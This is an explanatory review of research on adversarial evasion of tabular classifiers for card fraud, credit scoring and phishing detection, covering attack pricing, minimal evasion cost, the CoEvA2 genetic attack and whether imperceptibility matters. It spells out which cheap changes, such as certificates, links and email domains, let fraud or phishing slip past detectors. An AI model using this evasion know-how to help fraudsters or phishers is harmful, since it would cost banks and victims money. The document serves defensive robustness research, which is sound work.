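Niewzwaag and colleagues did not use prices, but their results also depended on the assumed attack. Their adversarially trained credit models resisted the attack used in training, and this protection transferred well between gradient attacks, but the models did much worse against random "salt-and-pepper" corruption. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection.

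### Email addresses at different prices

Some email domains are harder for a fraudster to get than others, so *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives each switch its own price. A Yahoo address costs $0.12 from an online shop, an EarthLink address costs $50 because it requires an internet subscription, and an rr.com address is impossible to get because the provider no longer issues them. A classifier can therefore continue to treat an rr.com address as a sign of honesty. A flat price of $0.20 for any domain would make the whole feature unreliable, because the fraudster could choose any domain.

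Their defence first trains a neural network against priced attacks. The network learns a row of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each category, and the defence merges categories whose embeddings are very close. A tree model trained on the merged categories can't tell the original ones apart, so a fraudster gains nothing by switching between categories that were merged. The table shows accuracy on IEEE-CIS against an attacker with a $10 budget.

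| Model | Undefended: no attack | Undefended: attacked | Defended: no attack | Defended: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.6% | 48.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| LightGBM | 81.2% | 53.9% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| CatBoost | 76.5% | 51.1% | 76.1% | 72.0% |

The undefended models did worse than the table suggests. The researchers balanced the data so that half the payments were fraudulent, and the attacker altered only those. If the random forest was equally accurate on both halves, then out of every 100 payments it caught about 42 of the 50 frauds, and the attack made it miss 36 of those 42. Much of the remaining accuracy came from classifying honest payments correctly.

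The defended random forest lost only 2.6 points of accuracy, and attacks within the $10 budget did not lower it further. This result depends on the budget. A stolen card costs $20 or $25 on the new price list, so the model can safely rely on the card type only if fraudsters won't pay that much. The earlier experiment found an average profit of $125 per payment against TabNet, and a fraudster who expects anything close to that would buy the card.

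### The cheapest way past a phishing detector

Rather than fix a budget, an evaluator can ask what the cheapest successful attack on each record costs. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, define this as the *minimal evasion cost*:

$$\text{MEC}(x) = \min \{\, C(x, x') : x' \text{ is classified as legitimate} \,\}.$$

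The experiment used a public dataset of 11,055 websites with 30 features. Each feature is −1 (typical of phishing), 0 (neutral) or +1 (typical of a legitimate site). The attacker can only increase these values, which means removing suspicious signs. Prices measure time and effort, not money. A change that takes up to a day is priced at one unit, and a change that takes several weeks at four.

| Kind of feature | Examples | One step up | From −1 to +1 |
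|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Semi-domain | Length of domain registration, Google listing | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Age of the domain, traffic | 4 | 8 |

Under a stricter price list, an attacker cannot raise an infrastructure feature all the way to +1. This limit reflects how little time phishers have. Allagan and colleagues cite research in which the median campaign lasted less than 21 hours.

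They trained logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost, and tested 300 phishing sites that all four models had detected. They searched in order of cost to find the exact minimum cost for each site, up to a limit of 18 units. They compared six sets of features, and the table shows three of them.

| Features | Price list | Accuracy | Median cost | Sites that could not evade |
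|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Either | 93–97% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | Standard | 87–90% | 2 | 0% |
| The same eight | Strict | 87–90% | 2 | 0% for logistic regression, 17–19% for the others |
| Seven surface features | Standard | 86–87% | 1 | 0% |

With all 30 features, the median effort needed for a site to evade detection was two units for every model. Three surface features accounted for at least 78 percent of the changes. For gradient-boosted trees, these were the links, the certificate and where the page's form sends its data.

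The set of eight features was meant to rely on features that are hard to change, but it included the security certificate, which a phisher can get for free within a day. Almost every attack changed the certificate first. Under the strict price list, the sites that could not evade detection were mainly those that already had a good certificate, because they had no cheap improvement left.

An attacker needs few attempts to find these changes. Limiting a simpler search to 50 queries increased the share of sites that resisted attacks with a budget of 2 by at most 8 percentage points.

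### What the cost-floor proposition proves

Allagan and colleagues explain the similar medians with a proposition. Let $c_{\min}$ be the lowest price of any single change, and suppose that a share α of detected phishing sites can evade with one change at that price. Then

$$\Pr(\text{MEC} \le c_{\min}) \ge \alpha.$$

If α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost can't exceed the lowest price, $c_{\min}$. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is immediate, because any site that can evade at the lowest price has a minimal evasion cost no higher than that price.

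For the seven surface features, α was 0.62, so by the proposition the median had to be 1. For all 30 features, α was only 0.31, so the proposition allows any median from 1 upwards and doesn't explain the observed median of 2.

Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the cost of changing features rather than on the complexity of the model, and that the cheapest available change limits it. Their experiments support this for four kinds of model with ordinary training. Adversarial training, which they did not try, can lower α without removing any feature, because the model learns not to change its decision over a new certificate alone. The results on payments show how much adversarial training can matter.

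Another of their tests suggests that attacks concentrate on certain features partly because they are cheap to change and partly because the model depends on them. They multiplied the prices of all surface changes by four, making them as expensive as infrastructure changes and more expensive than semi-domain ones. The median cost for gradient-boosted trees rose from 2 to 8, but attacks still concentrated on the same three features. The cheapest change that works sets the limit on robustness, and training can affect which changes work.

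The costs could also be too low, because Allagan and colleagues edited rows of numbers rather than working pages. When Gressel made a similar change to real phishing pages, side effects and technical limits stopped most attacks. However, Allagan and colleagues describe their attacker as weaker than a real one, who could also add features typical of legitimate sites.

### An overdraft as large as possible

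Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020), measured how much a bank could lose instead of how much the attacker spends. They attacked a random forest that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, had built to approve or reject overdrafts. The attacker can change 16 of the model's 46 features.

Three standard attacks changed between 17 and 80 percent of the decisions, but every altered record broke the bank's rules for valid data. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore built CoEvA2, a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 40 altered records, combines and mutates the best ones, and repeats this for 10,000 generations. It tries to minimise

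$$2p + d + \frac{100}{a} + 1000\,v,$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct decision (rejection), $d$ is the L2 distance from the original, $a$ is the amount of the overdraft and $v$ measures how badly the record breaks the rules. The weights reflect the bank's priorities: valid data first, then the amount at risk.

The table shows the share of 4,000 correctly rejected requests for which each version found a valid record that the model approved.

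| What the search considers | Any amount | More than 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Everything except the amount | 18.8% | 0% |
| Everything except the distance | 0% | 0% |

Attacks that ignored the amount succeeded slightly more often, so they would look better on success rate alone, but none would have cost the bank more than 1,000 units. When attacks took the amount into account, the successful ones quickly reached the largest overdraft the system allowed.

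The distance is needed here to keep the search near the original record, whereas in image research it is used to hide the change from people. Without it, the search moved too far away and never found a record that obeyed the rules.

CoEvA2 includes a gain but no prices, so it can't show whether an attack would be profitable. Each run also evaluates the model about 400,000 times, which would cost $4,000 at one cent per query.

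Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the system on 4,000 of the successful records, after which CoEvA2 failed on all 4,000 new requests they tried. This may be due more to CoEvA2's limitations than to the system's robustness. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) tested a successor, MoEvA2, on a credit-scoring task. Retraining reduced MoEvA2's success rate only from 97 to 82 percent, and combining retraining with a second defence reduced it to 77 percent.

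### Which results depend on the prices

Across these studies, a few cheap changes are enough for many attacks, and a larger budget often doesn't help the attacker. On IEEE-CIS, a fraudster with $19 has no more options than one with 30 cents. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026) found the same pattern in network data, where attacks did no more damage once the budget passed a small amount.

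Because success rises in steps, small pricing errors usually don't change the measured success rate. The IEEE-CIS success rates at $10 and $30 would be the same for any card price from just over $10 to $29.70. But an error that moves the price of a change from one side of the budget to the other can alter the result completely.

How the two kinds of training compare depends more on the attacker's gain than on the prices. On Home Credit, the loans are so large that a profit-seeking attacker can afford almost any change on the list. If the gain were a tenth of the loan, many of those changes would no longer be profitable, and training against a fixed budget might look better.

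None of the studies observed attackers buying these changes, and even the same research group can price a change very differently. On Kireev and colleagues' 2022 price list, adding $6,000 to an applicant's income costs $6,000. In the group's 2023 study, which includes a dataset of fraudulent credit applications, a fake payslip costs about $10 whatever income it shows. An attacker with $100 could therefore afford the extra income only on the second list. The 2023 study leaves the effect of a wrong price list for later research.

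## Does imperceptibility matter when no person inspects the input?

The cost calculations for the attacks on card payments leave out how suspicious the altered record looks. If a fraudster changes the device, the email domain and the card type, the calculation includes the $20.30 those changes cost but not the risk that someone notices them. Researchers disagree about whether this simplification is reasonable.

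### Who requires imperceptibility

Ballet and colleagues require imperceptibility because the false application has to look credible to an expert and fit the model's decision to approve it. Cartella and colleagues require it because staff may inspect risky transactions. He and colleagues take the requirement from image research and add that people notice altered values in a table more easily than altered pixels.

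He and colleagues illustrate this by showing a medical record next to its altered copy. The differences are easy to see only because the original is there, and an inspector usually doesn't have it.

Kireev and colleagues call imperceptibility ill-defined for tabular data and possibly irrelevant. A researcher who considers only subtle changes will never test an attack in which a fraudster raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still gets it accepted, even though a bank would lose more from that attack than from a subtle one.

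The strongest doubts about imperceptibility come from research on network intrusion detection, where software classifies records of network traffic. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) argue that measures tuned to human perception "have no meaning" for data that people don't perceive. They count changed features instead, because an attacker may control only a few. Teuffenbach and Piatkowska propose a measure of attack cost in *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection* and, according to a review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, also question whether human perception is relevant to such data. The review attributes a similar view to Multi-SpacePhish, a 2022 phishing study that did not require changes to be completely invisible.

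Gressel notes that in most tabular data, only an expert could judge whether a change is imperceptible. For phishing, Gressel keeps the imperceptibility requirement but applies it to what a visitor sees, before software turns the page into features.

Of the 53 studies in Dyrmishi and colleagues' review, 11 tried to make altered records plausible, 5 discussed plausibility but challenged its strict application, and 37 did neither. The 11 did not share a definition of plausibility. Two applied only simple conditions, such as rounding to whole numbers and keeping values in range, one measured the distance to the nearest training record, and another used Lp norms.

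### Which attackers need a small change

Gilmer and colleagues listed what an attacker's altered input might have to achieve and looked for a real product or service that matched each case. The last column of the table adds a tabular equivalent.

| What the input must do | Gilmer and colleagues' example | Tabular equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Be indistinguishable from a given original | None found | A record whose earlier version the inspector holds |
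| Keep the content of a given original | A pirated boxing match | An insurance claim for one particular accident |
| Look real | A disguise that has to get past a camera and guards | A loan application that an officer reads |
| Deliver some content or function | Spam, malware | A card payment that has to bring in money |
| Nothing except fool the model | A face that unlocks a stolen phone | A made-up profile that nobody reads |

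"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no compelling case of an attacker who needs the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. Subtlety can help, because it makes an attack easier to deny and may let the attacker use it for longer. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change, such as a card fraudster, can try a more obvious one or start from a different input.

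The tabular equivalent in the first row does occur, for example when a bank rejects an application, the applicant reapplies with a higher income, and the bank has both versions. Attacks that query the model many times create the same situation. A small perturbation doesn't help the attacker here, because a near-copy of a rejected application is more suspicious than a completely different one.

An attack can also be too subtle. Gilmer and colleagues consider an attacker who has to get past both a face-recognition system and a human guard. They expect the attacker to prefer a good disguise, which fools both, to a pair of glasses that fools only the software. LowProFool is more like the glasses. In the earlier example, its best attack added about 3.2 pets and $3,000 of salary to the application. Suppose the applicant earns $30,000 and the loan officer thinks the loan requires $45,000. The officer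 reads "$33,000", notices nothing false, and rejects the application anyway. A subtle lie helps only if the officer is checking for lies and leaves the judgement of risk to the model. An officer who judges the risk personally has to see a higher salary, so the applicant may do better with a large lie and a forged payslip.

### When a person looks

In the kind of system that Cartella and colleagues describe, the model's score helps determine whether a person inspects the input. Suppose a card network accepts payments with a fraud score below 0.2, blocks those above 0.8, and sends the rest to its staff. A fraudulent payment initially scores 0.85. If the attacker changes the device, the score falls to 0.60 and an employee inspects the payment. If the attacker also changes the card, the score falls to 0.15 and the payment goes through without inspection. The larger perturbation is therefore safer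 for the attacker, even though it would be more perceptible by any distance measure.

Cartella and colleagues' test on a working fraud-detection system fits this pattern. The system accepted six altered transactions without human review, so their natural appearance did not matter. Another 29 received a lower risk score than the original, but not low enough for automatic acceptance. Imperceptibility could have mattered for those if a reviewer saw them, but the published results don't include what happened to them.

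The number of records people read also depends on where a company sets its threshold. Cartella and colleagues tuned their loan model on 140 applications from the German Credit data, and the rates they report imply the following counts.

| Threshold for the risk score | Applications flagged | Risky applications caught | Sound applications flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 of 140 | 16 of 42 | 8 |
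| 0.192 | 94 of 140 | 40 of 42 | 54 |

If an officer read every flagged application, the lower threshold would raise the share of applications the officer reads from 17 to 67 percent. The model and the applicants are the same in both rows. Two banks could therefore use the same model and differ widely in how much an attacker has to worry about human readers. These are loan applications with a high share of bad risks, so the percentages are a poor guide to card payments, where fraud is much rarer.

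Software can reject strange records too. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that a negative port number would immediately reveal that a network record had been altered. Their attack therefore follows rules learned from the training data, which roughly allow it to combine two properties only if at least one real record has both. Even under these rules, it caused misclassification rates above 95 percent on network data. When the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, it still succeeded about half the time.

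Sheatsley and colleagues drop human perception as a criterion but still require a form of plausibility. Their rules may be stricter than necessary, because they forbid some valid combinations of feature values that happen not to occur in the data. A real attacker can use those combinations if the defender has no filter for unfamiliar ones.

### What people notice on phishing pages

The attacks on loan and fraud models described earlier relied on assumptions about what people notice. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested what people notice. In phishing, software screens the page, and the person who sees it is the intended victim. A phisher earns nothing from a page that gets past the software but puts off every visitor.

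They trained a detector that caught 98 percent of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4 percent of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept altered pages that the detector missed. The alterations were small images at the bottom of the page, typing errors, a password box that displays the password, and a new background image. They also used real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector in 2022.

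The two studies had separate groups of 235 participants, all from the United States. Each person saw screenshots of 15 pages, one for each of 15 well-known brands, and rated how legitimate each page was. Seven of the pages were legitimate in both studies. In one study, the remaining eight were ordinary phishing pages. In the other, they were one page with each of the four alterations and four of the real evasive pages.

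| Type of phishing page | Share of ratings that identified it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| With typing errors | 85% |
| With footer images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56%, depending on the alteration |
| Real pages that had evaded a detector | 63% |

Typing errors made a page much easier to recognise, while the other three alterations made no statistically significant difference. A new background changes far more of the screen than a few misspelled words, so the amount of visible change was a poor guide to what people noticed. Norms have the same weakness because they also measure the size of a change.

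People could also recognise a page as phishing without noticing the alteration. Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 written explanations for pages with a new background. Only 3 mentioned the background, while 43 came from people who had recognised the page as phishing for another reason. For pages with typing errors, 69 of 93 explanations mentioned the errors. An attack can therefore fail even when its perturbation is imperceptible, as when the loan officer rejects an application because of the low salary without thinking about the pets.

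Even the typing errors could be worthwhile for a phisher. Suppose 1,000 people each receive a link to an ordinary phishing page. The detector misses 2 percent of the pages, so 20 people see one, and about 10 of them are deceived. If pages with typing errors always got past the detector, all 1,000 people would see one, and about 150 would be deceived. This assumption favors the phisher, because Yuan and colleagues selected pages that had already evaded their detector. But even if only a tenth of the altered pages got through, they would deceive about 15 people, still more than the ordinary pages. Real phishers seem willing to use noticeable alterations to evade detectors. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a security company's detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month, some with alterations that most laypeople would notice.

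The 63 percent for real evasive pages is harder to interpret because these pages covered only 8 of the 15 brands and had no unaltered versions for comparison. They may have been easier to recognise because of the changes that fooled the detector, or because their makers were less careful.

The participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so Yuan and colleagues treat the detection rates as an upper bound on what people would achieve in ordinary life. The evidence is indirect for loan applications and card payments, because the participants were members of the public looking at pictures of web pages, not tables of features. A loan officer has training, can ask for documents, and has no familiar brand to compare an application with.

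### Whether the correct answer has to stay the same

Semantic preservation is a separate requirement that the original answer still be right after the change. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 6 of the 53 studies considered it. Three avoided changing features that are strongly associated with one class. One preserved statistical relationships with the outcome, and another kept each feature within the values observed for the record's original class. Teuffenbach and Piatkowska doubt that human perception matters, but they argued that small perturbations help to preserve the correct answer in network data.

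Keeping features within the range of the original class is a weak safeguard. If one past defaulter earned $150,000, the rule allows an attacker to raise any defaulter's income to that amount, on the assumption that the applicant would still default.

Whether a bank should approve a loan depends on what the applicant did to change the record. Suppose the bank earns $1,500 if a borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. It should approve applicants whose chance of default is below 20 percent, the point at which expected gains and losses are equal. Now suppose an applicant with a 25 percent chance of default changes the application in one of three ways.

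| What the applicant does | Is the new record true? | Chance of default | Bank's expected profit from approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a pay rise that never happened | No | 25% | −$375 |
| Gets a lasting pay rise | Yes | 15% | +$375 |
| Registers a friend's car in their own name for a week | Yes | 25% | −$375 |

Whether an approval is an error depends on whether the change affects repayment, so a true record isn't enough. Approving the applicant who really earns more is not an error. The applicant with the car legally owns it but is no more likely to repay than before.

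Kireev and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to limit attacks to those that preserve the correct answer, since an affordable attack that works is a threat either way. This is convincing for card fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whatever device sends it. Every accepted version is therefore an error, and an evaluator gains nothing by checking whether each one is still fraud. The same reasoning applies to bot detection, since buying more likes for a bot account doesn't change what it is.

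The argument is weaker for loans. An evaluator who counts the genuine pay rise as a successful attack will report a flaw where the model has worked correctly. Training a model on such records can make it worse. In Kireev and colleagues' adversarial training, the model learns from the altered record $x'$ but keeps the original label $y$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{x'} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

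Here θ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for its error. If an applicant who earned $40,000 defaulted, the model may also learn to predict default for an otherwise identical applicant who earns $46,000. The training therefore assumes that the correct answer stays the same, although the definition of an attack does not require it. This assumption is appropriate if the extra income is a lie, but if the income is real, the model learns to give people too little credit for earning more.

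A defender could reply that the bank sees only the record and can't tell a lie from a pay rise. The right decision then depends on how common the lie is. If a share $s$ of the applicants who report this pay rise are lying, their average chance of default is

$$0.15(1 - s) + 0.25s = 0.15 + 0.10s.$$

This stays below 20 percent as long as fewer than half of them are lying. The bank can't infer the share who are lying from the size or price of the change, but it could reduce that share by asking for payslips.

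### Detection risk as a cost

Kireev and colleagues suggest a way to bring detection into their framework, although their experiments don't use it. The attacker can estimate the probability of being caught and subtract the expected loss from the gain. Let $g$ be the gain, $c$ the attack cost, $p$ the probability of detection and $L$ the penalty for being caught, all for an attack that the model accepts. If detection comes in time to stop the payment, the expected profit is

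$$(1 - p)g - c - pL.$$

For a gain of $200, a cost of $20 and a penalty of $100, this equals $180 − 300p$ dollars. The attack breaks even at $p = 0.6$. In general, the highest detection probability at which an attack still pays is

$$p^* = \frac{g - c}{g + L}.$$

The table applies this formula to three attackers, with invented penalties. The loan applicant is a thief who doesn't intend to repay.

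| Attacker | Gain | Cost | Penalty | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraudster, small payment | $200 | $20 | $100 | 60% |
| Card fraudster, large payment | $2,000 | $20 | $100 | 94% |
| Loan applicant using their real name | $10,000 | $10 | $100,000 | 9% |

This explains much of the disagreement between Ballet and colleagues and Kireev and colleagues. An anonymous fraudster who loses little when caught can tolerate a high risk of detection, unlike an applicant who has given the bank a real name and address and could face prosecution. If $p$ is zero, the formula gives the utility that Kireev and colleagues use. As the penalty grows, the acceptable risk approaches zero, and imperceptibility becomes nearly the strict requirement that Ballet and colleagues describe.

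By the same formula, lowering the detection probability by one percentage point is worth $(g + L)/100$, which is $3 for the small payment, $21 for the large one and $1,100 for the loan. Suppose the fraudster with the $200 payment can fool the model in two ways. Changing the device and the email domain costs $0.30 and has a 30 percent risk of detection. Using another card costs $20 and has a 10 percent risk. The expected profits are $109.70 and $150, so the second attack is better for the fraudster, but a search for the cheapest successful attack would return the first.

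The timing of detection matters as well. If the bank discovers the fraud only in an audit, after the fraudster has spent the money, the gain is no longer at risk and the expected profit becomes

$$g - c - pL.$$

With the original figures, this is $180 − 100p$ dollars, so the fraudster makes $80 even if the audit always finds the fraud. An audit can still help the bank improve its model, but it deters this fraudster only if the penalty exceeds $180.

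Using an attack for longer, which Gilmer and colleagues discuss, also has a large effect on profit. Suppose a fraudster buys a card for $20 and makes $200 payments until the bank stops one, which costs the fraudster $100. If each payment has the same detection probability $p$, the expected number of successful payments is $(1 - p)/p$. At 10 percent, the fraudster can expect 9 successful payments and a profit of $1,680. At 5 percent, those figures rise to 19 payments and $3,680. A change that lowers the detection probability could therefore be worth making for the whole series even if the gain on any single payment would not justify it.

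Treating detection as a cost removes the need to choose between imperceptibility and money, but someone still has to measure $p$. Kireev and colleagues mention public statistics as a source. An average rate would help show which payments are worth attacking, but not which changes the attacker should make. If every altered payment has the same 10 percent risk, the cheapest successful change is still the best. Choosing between a new device and a new card requires a separate probability for each altered record.

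Feature weights and outlier measures might help predict those probabilities, but only if researchers check them against what reviewers and filters catch. For example, a bank could mix altered applications with genuine ones and give them to its loan officers without showing them the originals. It would also have to count the genuine applications that the officers reject as false, because an officer who rejected every application would catch all the altered ones. In the phishing studies, participants misjudged 12 to 14 percent of the legitimate pages.
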